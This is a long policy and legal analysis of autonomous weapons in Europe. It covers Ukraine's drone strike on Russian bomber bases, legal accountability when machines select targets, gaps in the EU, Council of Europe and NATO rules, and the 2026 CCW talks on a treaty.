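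Access can also disappear for other reasons. In June 2026, US export controls barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most cyber-capable models, and the resulting worldwide shutdown lasted 18 days, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. Fix and Fiott report that in October, Washington suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine, including early warnings of ballistic missiles. NATO's border plan is also vulnerable to a US cutoff because its Maven targeting software comes from an American company.

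### The case for faster adoption

Many European defence analysts conclude that Europe should adopt military AI faster and build more of it at home. The ICDS brief argues that European allies should be able to use advanced AI models in defence without the United States. ICDS's *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026) warns that Europe risks falling behind in a transition as important as the arrival of drones. Kasapoğlu argues that Western militaries must adapt faster to keep deterring Russia, and adds that Ukraine's drones rely heavily on Chinese sensors, motors and batteries. Buying European software would not remove that dependence.

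If Russia and Europe are modelled as two players in a game, Europe gets the worst outcome when Russia automates its weapons and Europe is too slow to respond. In that model, no promise from Moscow would make restraint feel safe to European governments.

Europe could keep human approval for attacks and still limit the disadvantage of being slower than a rival. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) recommends "AI latency", an idea borrowed from nuclear policy, where a latent power has no bomb but could build one quickly. A European army could similarly develop and test target-selection software but keep it switched off, and require human approval until a rival forced it to drop that requirement. It would then be at a disadvantage for a few weeks rather than years, so Europe could hold back without trusting its rivals as much. However, Russia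 would know the software existed and couldn't verify that it was off.

In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) supports integrating AI across the alliance but warns that doing so creates more room for human error and miscalculation. Csernatoni wants Europe to accept that some targeting decisions must stay slow, and to treat the time a person needs to overrule software as a strategic asset. This is compatible with much of the case for speed, because faster purchasing, data sharing and drone defence don't require a machine to choose which vehicle to attack.

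### The attack on Russia's bomber bases

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service showed that cheap drones can reach nuclear-capable forces. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes 18 months of preparation, in which agents smuggled about 150 small drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on lorries whose drivers did not know what they were carrying. Near air bases, the cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off.

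In Operation Spiderweb, Ukrainian drones hit aircraft at four Russian bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. An attack on a fifth base failed because the munitions exploded on the way there (Janes, *Operation Spiderweb*, 2025). Ukraine claimed to have struck more than 40 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's cruise missile carriers. US officials estimated that about 20 aircraft were hit and around ten of them destroyed. CSIS puts the cost of each drone at $600 to $1,000, so the 117 drones cost roughly $70,000 to $117,000 in total.

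People flew the drones in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web remotely. According to CSIS, the pilots were outside Russia and received video over Russian mobile phone networks. Because that link was slow, an open-source autopilot called ArduPilot kept each drone stable while it waited for commands. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says the autopilot also let the drones stay on course when pilots temporarily lost the signal.

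There is less evidence for anything beyond this. Ukraine reportedly trained software on old Soviet bombers in a museum to recognise their weak points. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* reports that this software took over if the signal lagged or failed. CSIS considers AI-assisted targeting likely, but notes that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike. On this evidence, the attack used remote piloting with an autopilot, and perhaps terminal guidance. There is no public evidence of onboard target selection.

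A repeat of the attack might need more autonomy. CSIS recommends denying attackers the use of mobile networks. If Russia did so, Ukraine would have the same reason to move target selection onto the drone as jamming gives it at the front.

Russia called the attack terrorism. According to Trump, President Vladimir Putin told him that Russia would have to respond. On 6 June, Russia launched a large missile and drone attack on Kyiv and other cities, which its defence ministry presented as retaliation. It did not use nuclear weapons, although its published doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows their use if an attack on critical sites would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond.

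This restraint is encouraging, but the circumstances favoured it. Russia's land-based missiles and submarines were untouched, so it could still retaliate against any nuclear attack. The bombers had also been launching conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, which gave Ukraine an obvious reason to attack them that was unrelated to nuclear war. The same attack during a crisis between Russia and NATO could look like the start of an attempt to disarm Russia.

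Chatham House treats the operation as a warning to NATO, because many states and armed groups have access to similar technology and could use it against military or civilian sites. Europe's nuclear forces are fairly exposed on land. Britain bases all its nuclear submarines at one Scottish port, and France's nuclear-armed aircraft use only a few airfields. Small drones cannot reach submarines already at sea, which greatly limits what a first strike could achieve. Shelters, guards and dispersal would reduce the danger further.

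### Nuclear warning and decision time

Software could also affect nuclear risk by changing how governments detect an attack and decide what to do. A leader's decision time is a missile's flight time minus the time it takes sensors to detect the missile, officers to check the warning and forces to carry out an order. If the missile flies for ten minutes and these steps take two, four and two minutes, the leader has two minutes to decide.

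If software cuts the time needed to check a warning from four minutes to one, the leader has five minutes to decide instead of two. That gain disappears if the armed forces plan to respond three minutes sooner, or if the rival fields missiles that arrive three minutes earlier. The leader might also have more time but worse information, if the software saves time by removing a person who would have doubted the warning. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more.

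The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* lists malfunctions, false data and overreliance on software among the risks to nuclear command and warning. It recommends using AI there only in applications that states have thoroughly tested, with backup systems and procedures for manual intervention. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States, but not Russia, pledged to keep people in control of every action critical to a decision on nuclear use.

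That pledge does not cover a conventional drone that damages a nuclear warning system. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones reportedly struck two Russian radar sites, at Armavir and near Orsk, that detect ballistic missiles. People chose those targets and could weigh the risk of striking them. An autonomous drone searching for radars could not account for that risk unless its designers had supplied the necessary information, and a detector trained on the shape of an antenna cannot identify the antenna's purpose. Designers could store the coordinates of nuclear warning sites as places the drone must never attack, but this would protect the sites only while the drone could determine its own position.

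## Legal accountability when a machine selects the target

If an autonomous weapon kills somebody unlawfully, only the people who built, ordered or launched it, and the state they work for, can be held legally responsible. Most of these people are liable only if they broke a particular rule in a particular state of mind. The rules on attacks largely assume that a person considers the target before striking it, but when a drone selects its own target, nobody has chosen the exact target before it takes off.

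### Duties that apply at launch

Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and every NATO member except the United States and Türkiye are parties to it. The basic rules on attacks also bind the United States and Türkiye, as customary law.

The ICRC's position paper argues that each strike by an autonomous weapon is a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. It reasons that people have to make the legal judgements and that activation is their last chance to do so, though it acknowledges that other views exist. An existing protocol on mines similarly applies several rules on attacks from the moment somebody lays the mine.

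**Distinction** means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a bus is one only while it serves a military purpose, such as carrying troops. The ICRC pointed out to states in August 2026 that a bus could lose that status between launch and strike. A commander can therefore meet this duty much more easily with a weapon that targets tanks or radars than with one that targets the utility trucks soldiers have borrowed, since fleeing civilians may be driving the same model. On the ICRC's reading, launching a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it.

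Attacks on people are harder to reconcile with distinction. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected within seconds, and a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it to a sensor. The law also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. In *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, Sari applies this rule to the reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut. He argues that if the drones could not recognise a surrender, using them may have been unlawful even if no soldier tried to surrender.

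An autonomous drone may target a person its operators never considered, long after they launched it. Artillery gunners, by contrast, aim at a position they believe the enemy holds now, and the shell lands within a minute or so. Armies lawfully fire shells at trenches, although shells, like drones, can't recognise a surrender.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both can change after launch, for example if civilians move into a farmhouse or the tank next to it breaks down and loses most of its military value. A commander can realistically judge every possible strike in advance in an empty wood, but doing so in a city is close to impossible. According to the ICRC, the commander also can't justify a disproportionate strike by pointing to proportionate ones, unless they all belong to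 one limited operation, such as destroying the radars of a single air defence system.

Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. An operator can't cancel an attack by a drone with no radio link. The ICRC rejects the excuse that jamming made cancellation unfeasible if the army could feasibly have used another weapon that let someone intervene. The law might require an army to use a fibre-optic drone where one could reach the same target. The duty to take precautions can also favour autonomy. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that some experts consider weapons with AI safer than unguided bombs and shells, which can't detect what they will hit.

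Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether a machine can verify the target. Sari argues that verification is incomplete at launch, so the attack is unlawful unless the drone can finish it. The ICRC insists that people can't delegate legal judgements to a machine, so they must restrict the area, time and type of target until every possible strike is lawful. The two views lead to similar results where civilians are absent, because Sari accepts that operators who choose such an area have separated combatants from civilians themselves.

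Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can still do this review long before an autonomous weapon is launched, but autonomy makes it harder. The ICRC says that reviewers must be able to predict how the weapon will behave, and must review it again after any change that affects how it selects or attacks targets. When software is updated often, lawyers have to keep deciding whether an update requires a new review.

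Article 36 does not require states to publish their weapons reviews. A review might have approved the software reportedly used in Zaporizhzhia, because a program that finds propane tanks can lawfully be used in an attack on an army fuel depot.

### What a court would have to prove

Breaking one of these rules is not automatically a crime. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes, and in most cases its statute requires more than carelessness for a conviction.

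| Who | Possible basis | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | War crime (Articles 8 and 30 of the ICC statute) | Intent and knowledge |
| Commander who ordered the attack | Ordering a war crime (Articles 25 and 30) | Intent and knowledge |
| Commander who failed to prevent or punish a crime | Command responsibility (Article 28) | Knew, or should have known, about subordinates' crimes |
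| State | State responsibility | Usually none beyond what the broken rule requires |
| Manufacturer's staff | Assisting a war crime (Article 25) | Purpose of making the crime easier |
| Manufacturing company | National law on negligence or defective products | Carelessness, or no fault at all |

Under Article 30, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have interpreted the second condition as requiring near certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is not enough.

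Under this standard, convicting a commander who launches many drones could depend on whether each strike counts as a separate attack. Suppose a commander launches 1,000 drones, each with an independent 1% chance of attacking a civilian car. The chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%, so the commander is nearly certain that the operation will hit civilians. But if each strike is a separate attack, as the ICRC proposes, the commander expects any particular attack not to hit civilians. A definition meant to protect civilians could therefore make a conviction harder, although prosecutors could argue that the whole launch was one indiscriminate operation.

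National courts may be less restrictive. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this includes recklessness. A commander who knew about the 1% and didn't care might be guilty under that standard.

Article 28 covers crimes committed by forces under a commander's control. Its "should have known" standard is close to negligence, but a drone can't commit a crime, and if the operator made an innocent mistake, there is no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Article 28 would apply if crews repeatedly sent drones at civilian buildings and their commander ignored the reports.

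### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The ICC can try Russians for war crimes in Ukraine because Ukraine has accepted its jurisdiction. In 2024, it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over missile attacks on the power grid. Prosecutors therefore don't necessarily need to identify the person who launched an attack.

People chose the petrol station as a target, so the first issue is whether the law allowed them to attack it. A station that fuels army lorries can be a military objective. But local air defence officials told Kramer that in its tests over the city, Russia was aiming at civilian objects, such as pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres.

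If the operators knew that the station was purely civilian, they intentionally directed an attack at a civilian object. That is a war crime, and would be one even if the drone had missed. They would be guilty whether they or the software picked the tank, and so would the commander who ordered the attack. Convicting the operators of deliberately killing the three victims would be harder, because prosecutors would have to show that they wanted to kill people or were nearly certain that blowing up propane at a petrol station in a city would do so.

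The drone's error in flying into a wall matters more if the station was a lawful target. If the operators had good reason to trust its navigation, the deaths were probably an accident under criminal law. But if earlier drones had kept hitting buildings, launching another over a city may have breached the duty to take precautions, and a national court might find it reckless. In either case the failure was one of navigation, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall.

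Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended these deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This objection is fairly strong if the station was a lawful target but weak if it was civilian, because a gunner who shells a market doesn't select a victim either.

Nvidia is an unlikely defendant, because the ICC can't try companies and selling a general-purpose computer is weak evidence of a purpose to assist a war crime. The engineers who trained the detector are closer to the attack, but prosecutors would need evidence that they meant it to be used to target civilian petrol stations.

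Civil claims against weapons makers are also difficult. American law often protects contractors that built what the government specified and warned it about known dangers. New EU rules on defective products, which take effect on 9 December 2026, cover software and don't require proof of fault. But a drone may not count as defective if it hits what its buyer trained it to hit.

### An allied sensor and a civilian aircraft

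Suppose that, in peacetime, a Lithuanian sensor labels a light aircraft as an attack drone. Poland's rules let its interceptors fire automatically on a confirmed track from an ally. A Polish interceptor destroys the aircraft while it is still over Lithuania, killing two people.

Outside armed conflict, there are no war crimes, but human rights law sets a stricter standard than the law of war. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary, for example to protect others from violence. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers had shot three IRA members in Gibraltar after being told that the three could detonate a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this, but held that Britain had violated the right to life by how it planned and controlled the operation. A government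 that gives an automatic interceptor a wrong label could be found in violation for the same reason.

Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaks an international obligation. Two states can be responsible for the same death in several ways:

- **Separate breaches.** Poland fired without checking, and Lithuania failed to protect people in its airspace by sending a label it should have verified. This is the most natural fit.
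- **Assistance.** Lithuania helped Poland to commit a wrongful act. This requires Lithuania to have known the circumstances that made the act wrongful, and it believed that the aircraft was a drone.
- **One joint act.** If both countries ran the system through a joint body, each could be responsible for the same act. The families could pursue either state but could not recover more than their total loss.

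A NATO commander's involvement would complicate this, because a court might attribute the decision to the alliance, which is not a party to the Convention.

Criminal charges would probably fail against the Lithuanian operator, who thought the label only triggered a warning, and against the Polish officer, who trusted the label. Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, call this the "many hands" scenario. Each person may have acted reasonably while the two governments' rules were dangerous together, so it makes more sense to hold the governments responsible.

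### The right to life across borders

The Convention protects people within a state's "jurisdiction", which normally means its territory. The families could therefore bring a case against Lithuania, after trying the Lithuanian courts. Poland might argue that people in a foreign country's airspace were outside its jurisdiction. The Court used this reasoning in 2001 to reject a case about NATO's bombing of a Belgrade television station. In 2021, in *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, it held that Russia had no jurisdiction during the five days of active fighting in the two countries' 2008 war, partly because of the chaos.

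The European Court of Human Rights moved away from this position in July 2025, when it found in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) that Russia's strategically planned attacks had brought their victims within Russia's jurisdiction and were "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". Strasbourg Observers (2025) calls the judgment a watershed. Three months later, however, in *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), a smaller panel again found no jurisdiction over the five days of fighting in the 2008 war, although it held that Russia should have investigated the death of a photojournalist.

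The July ruling may be less useful to victims of a malfunction, because the Court relied on deliberate attacks meant to assert control over people and places. A single interceptor reacting to a bad label doesn't resemble those attacks. The families' better argument for Polish jurisdiction may be that Lithuania had agreed to let Poland police part of its airspace, since the Court has accepted jurisdiction where a state exercises public powers abroad with the host's consent.

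The July ruling also covered Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The Court thought the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. It held Russia responsible without deciding who had fired the missile, because Russia was accountable for the actions of both its own soldiers and the separatists. A state can therefore be liable for a mistaken identification even if nobody can name the person who made it.

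The Zaporizhzhia victims' families can't bring a case against Russia in that court, because the Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 and the Convention stopped applying to Russia's actions on 16 September that year. Ukraine still has a duty to investigate the deaths. The families can submit a claim to the Council of Europe's Register of Damage for Ukraine, which records losses caused by Russia's unlawful acts, but registering a claim doesn't make Russia pay.

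### Does autonomy leave nobody responsible?

Governments disagree about whether the law has an accountability gap. Reuters (2026) reports that Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient, while other states want new rules to close the gap. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control.

The argument that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap starts with intent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a prosecution is unlikely if software attacks something nobody could foresee, because no one meant to attack it. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, also warn of a psychological problem, a "moral buffer" between people and what their weapons do. An operator who feels less responsible may check less carefully.

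The usual answer is that whoever fields the weapon remains responsible. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* notes that the law binds a commander who uses a drone swarm exactly as it binds one who orders an artillery strike, and calls the difficulty "practical rather than doctrinal". The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft similarly says that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines".

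To say that nobody is responsible when a machine selects the target goes too far, because the state can still be responsible and launching the weapon is a human decision. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a town has done something wrong, whatever the weapon hits.

The argument that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap can exaggerate how often people answer for mistakes made without them. No court tried anyone for the 290 deaths on Iran Air Flight 655. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised human soldier. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects to setting humans against machines. People plan and launch every autonomous attack,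 so the useful comparison is between two ways of organising human decisions.

But the reply uses "responsible" to mean both having duties and being guilty of a crime. A commander can have duties over a weapon without being guilty of a crime when it fails. For example, a commander might follow the manual, rely on a proper legal review and still launch a drone with a hidden fault that kills a family. The state might owe compensation, but probably no individual would have committed a war crime. The comparison with artillery is also imperfect, since a gunner at least knows where the gun is pointing.

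Many human errors also leave a gap in legal accountability, so autonomy doesn't create the gap, but it could widen it. When a pilot misidentifies a car, investigators can ask what the pilot saw and whether the mistake was reckless. When software makes the same mistake, there may be no comparable decision to examine, and each person involved can blame someone else's work. The gap is widest in criminal law when the error was unforeseen. It is much narrower for deliberate attacks on civilian targets, and for states that a court has jurisdiction over.

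### When the drone leaves no record

Even a clear rule can't be applied if nobody can establish the facts. Castellanos-Jankiewicz warns that once jamming cuts a drone's link, nobody can verify what it detected, and only what people did before launch remains relevant to liability. In the ICRC's view, legal assessment should focus on those actions anyway. The important evidence would be the order, the search area, the time limit, the categories of target, the software version and its test results. The attacker holds almost all of this evidence, which puts victims at a disadvantage.

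In Zaporizhzhia, the wreckage can help show what the software looked for, but not who chose the station or whether they thought the army used it. Intercepted messages, captured soldiers or leaked orders might reveal those facts, which would largely decide whether the attack was a war crime.

A government that keeps no logs of how a weapon selected its target may protect its officers from criminal conviction, because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But it may also weaken its own defence at the European Court of Human Rights, where judges may draw conclusions against a government that withholds evidence only it has.

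Even if a drone transmits nothing, its crew can keep records at the launch site. The GGE's December draft would require states to have effective ways of investigating incidents that may have broken the law. Responsible Statecraft goes further and proposes independent inquiries with binding access, modelled on those for aviation accidents. Russia is unlikely to let such investigators near its drone units during a war. Lithuania and Poland have much less reason to refuse. Without matching logs from both countries, neither could show whether the fatal mistake was in the label or in the decision to fire based on it.

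## European and international rules and their gaps

International humanitarian law governs attacks with autonomous weapons as it does attacks with any other weapon, but the rules that European institutions have written specifically for AI mostly exclude armed forces. Under the EU's AI Act, software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk and must record events automatically while it runs, whereas no treaty obliges Lithuania or Poland to log how an interceptor chose its target.

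### What the European rules cover

The EU's 2024 AI Act binds companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU. Designers of high-risk systems must help users stay aware of automation bias, which would also be a suitable requirement for software that proposes targets. But Article 2(3) excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". One reason given in the preamble is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

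The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), a law firm's overview, explains that the Act may apply if a system also has a use outside defence, such as border management. NATO's planned sensor network could easily produce such cases, because a camera that recognises Russian military vehicles can also detect smugglers' vans. The Act might then require logs and human oversight when border guards use the software, but would not when the army uses the same software.

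The European Defence Fund pays for joint research and development. According to CMS, the European Commission announced €1.07 billion for 57 projects in April 2026. Article 10(6) of the Fund's 2021 regulation bars the Fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in "strikes against humans".

This is the only binding EU rule of the four discussed here that deals directly with autonomous weapons, and it is narrow:

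- It requires only the *possibility* of human control. A drone with an approval button could qualify even if the army that bought it later switched the button off.
- It concerns strikes against humans, so an interceptor that attacks drones by itself can receive money. It is less clear whether a munition that attacks a tank with three people inside can.
- It makes an explicit exception for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".
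- It applies to projects the Fund pays for. EU governments spent about €343 billion on defence in 2024, and the Fund hands out roughly 0.3% of that a year.

The regulation also does not define "meaningful human control", so the Commission and its expert reviewers must decide case by case whether a project provides it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024 and is open to countries outside Europe, requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But under Article 3(4), matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". Parties also need not apply the convention to national security activities, though these must still be consistent with international human rights law. The older European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for defence, so the European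 Court of Human Rights could rule on Russian attacks in Ukraine.

NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI apply to armed forces. The allies adopted them in 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. They cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias reduction. They are political commitments that no court can enforce, and they don't mention autonomous weapons or require a person to approve a strike.

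Under the principle on responsibility, the allies promise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and that "clear human responsibility shall apply". This closely resembles Lowin's promise about NATO's border zone and has the same weakness, since a commander can be responsible for a machine that nobody is watching. The governability principle could be more demanding, because it calls for the ability to take steps such as "disengagement or deactivation of systems" that behave in unintended ways. A munition with no radio link would have difficulty meeting that standard unless it could detect its own misbehaviour and break off. However, no ally can be forced to follow this principle, even though it is the rule most likely to restrict such a munition.

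### One munition that escapes all four

Suppose a start-up in a country in both the EU and NATO builds a loitering munition with private investors' money. The munition searches 20 square kilometres for armoured vehicles, attacks whatever its detector selects and has no radio link. The company sells it only to its own country's army.

| Rule | Why it does not stop the munition | What would change this |
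|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Only the army uses the munition | Border police use the same detector |
| European Defence Fund | The project receives no EU money | The company applies for a grant, though it could argue that the munition targets vehicles, not humans |
| Council of Europe AI convention | The munition is a matter of national defence | A police force uses the same detector |
| NATO's principles | They are not binding, and the defence ministry judges its own compliance | Allies apply political pressure |

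The army still has to obey the law on attacks and carry out a legal review of the munition. But it doesn't have to publish the review, log which targets the munition selects or provide a way to recall it. None of the four sets of rules binds Russia.

The company could also have used EU money to develop the munition, provided the design included an optional radio link and an approval button. The army could then have bought a version without them. The rules therefore depend more on who paid for the software and who else uses it than on the danger to people in the search area.

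### A partial ban proposed in Strasbourg

In January 2023, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, received a proposal for closing this gap. *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (Cottier, 2023) recommended a middle way between a complete ban and no regulation. Cottier, a Swiss member, wrote the report for the Assembly's legal affairs committee, which had unanimously approved the draft resolution.

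Under the proposal, states would recognise that existing law prohibits fully autonomous weapons that kill without meaningful human control. They would regulate other weapons with some autonomy by requiring appropriate human control throughout the weapons' life, keeping responsibility with people and reducing the risks of failure. The long-term aim was a CCW protocol or a separate convention. Until then, states would write a non-binding code of conduct and update it regularly.

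The proposal is inconsistent about which weapons it would prohibit. Cottier's summary describes them as those without "any meaningful human control". The draft resolution supports a two-tier approach, which came from a group of European states and describes them as operating "completely outside any human control and a responsible chain of command". The second description covers far fewer weapons. Someone has to switch on and launch almost any weapon, so a government could say that even the drone in Zaporizhzhia was under some human control. Under the summary's wording, the government would also have to show that the control was meaningful.

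The draft invited governments to start the work in the Council of Europe if the Geneva talks failed to produce a code or a treaty in a reasonable time. Russia is no longer a member, so it could not veto a text there, but the text would not bind Russia. The organisation's statute also excludes national defence, so governments would have to present the text as a human rights agreement.

The European Parliament endorsed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in September 2018. In May 2026, CMS still listed it among the institutions calling for strict limits on such weapons when they lack meaningful human control. The Parliament's resolutions don't bind the member states' armed forces. It has more influence over EU spending, because it legislates on the Defence Fund with the governments. It could, for example, ask for the next version of the fund's funding bar to require human control in practice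 instead of just the possibility of it.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The AI Act leaves rules on lethal force to international law. The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do after the expert group's September report.

Support for a treaty had grown before the meeting. In September 2025, 42 states said the expert group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Ireland and four countries outside Europe then proposed a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Their proposal left the choice of specific prohibitions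 to the negotiators.

Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Either way, they were a large majority of the CCW's 128 parties, but the consensus rule in practice gives every party a veto.

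The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that any discussion has to balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. It also blocked the agenda on the first day.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of how the wording then changed. Løvold favours a treaty, and part of the account relies on what delegates said outside a closed meeting, but it quotes the successive drafts:

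| Time | What the expert group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or alternatively "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or alternatively an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
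| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

By 2:00 on Saturday, the majority had given up the promise of a binding treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference adopted the last version of the text.

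European states were divided over a protocol. Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the push for one, and Russia did the most to stop it. Switzerland had supported negotiations in 2025 and called the CCW the most suitable forum. A Swiss ambassador presided over the conference. It is harder to tell how strongly other European governments would have backed a binding text, because the conference decides by consensus and doesn't have to record a vote.

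### What the new mandate allows

The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, it can draft rules and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The states will choose between the two only after the drafting is finished.

This goes slightly further than the previous mandate, from 2023, in which states asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025). The group can now write the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

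Diplomats fought hard over the verb in the mandate, but a weak verb doesn't necessarily lead to a weak result. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which led to a binding treaty. In 2002, CCW states told an expert group to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions without saying that it would be binding, and a year later it became the CCW's fifth protocol. However, the cybercrime mandate named a convention and the munitions mandate included the word "negotiate", while the 2026 mandate does neither.

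The consensus rule is a bigger obstacle than the mandate's wording. The mandate does not prevent the group from proposing a ban, but Russia or the United States can block the proposal in the group, and again when states decide on its legal form. Routine business can suffer too. Reaching Critical Will reports that the CCW's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

### Ways around the veto

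The CCW itself may offer a way to start negotiations without consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. All states would be invited, including those outside the CCW. The convention has 128 parties, so a majority is 65. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, only one more than needed, and some of them may not be willing to bypass Russia and the United States.

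A conference under Article 8 might run into the same problem. It has to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so Russia could argue that it still had a veto.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in 2025, 156 states backed its resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Russia and the United States did not back it. The resolution is not binding and calls on the CCW's parties to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The AI Act leaves autonomous weapons to international law, but the CCW has put off its main decision until at least 2028.

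The Assembly could go further and start treaty negotiations itself. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. States can also negotiate outside the UN. They did so for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, though Russia and the United States joined neither.

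Governments that want a treaty can negotiate it within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where they can include the main military powers but may end up with very weak rules. Their alternative is to write stronger rules in another forum, probably without Russia.

### Would a treaty make Europe safer?

Supporters of a treaty want to agree on rules before armies get used to operating without them. The ICRC (2026) warns that once autonomous weapons are in wide use, their risks will be "far harder to contain". This fits Nadibaidze's claim that repeated practice makes reduced human control seem normal. Armies that have bought thousands of munitions and trained their crews would also lose more from a ban. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding instrument by 2026, but the chair of the Geneva talks told Reuters in March that states would realistically miss that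 deadline.

The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently is a precedent for acting early. CCW states adopted it before any army had used such lasers widely, and Russia and the United States later joined. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas drones that resist jamming are among the things they want most.

Existing law doesn't settle every question about autonomous weapons, although Russia and the United States consider it sufficient. Sari and the ICRC, for example, disagree about whether a machine may finish verifying a target. States could resolve such disputes by agreeing on guidance, without a treaty, but a government could abandon the guidance whenever it became inconvenient.

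A treaty could also add simpler rules. The ICRC (2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks. The table applies these two rules to cases from the war in Ukraine and NATO's plans.
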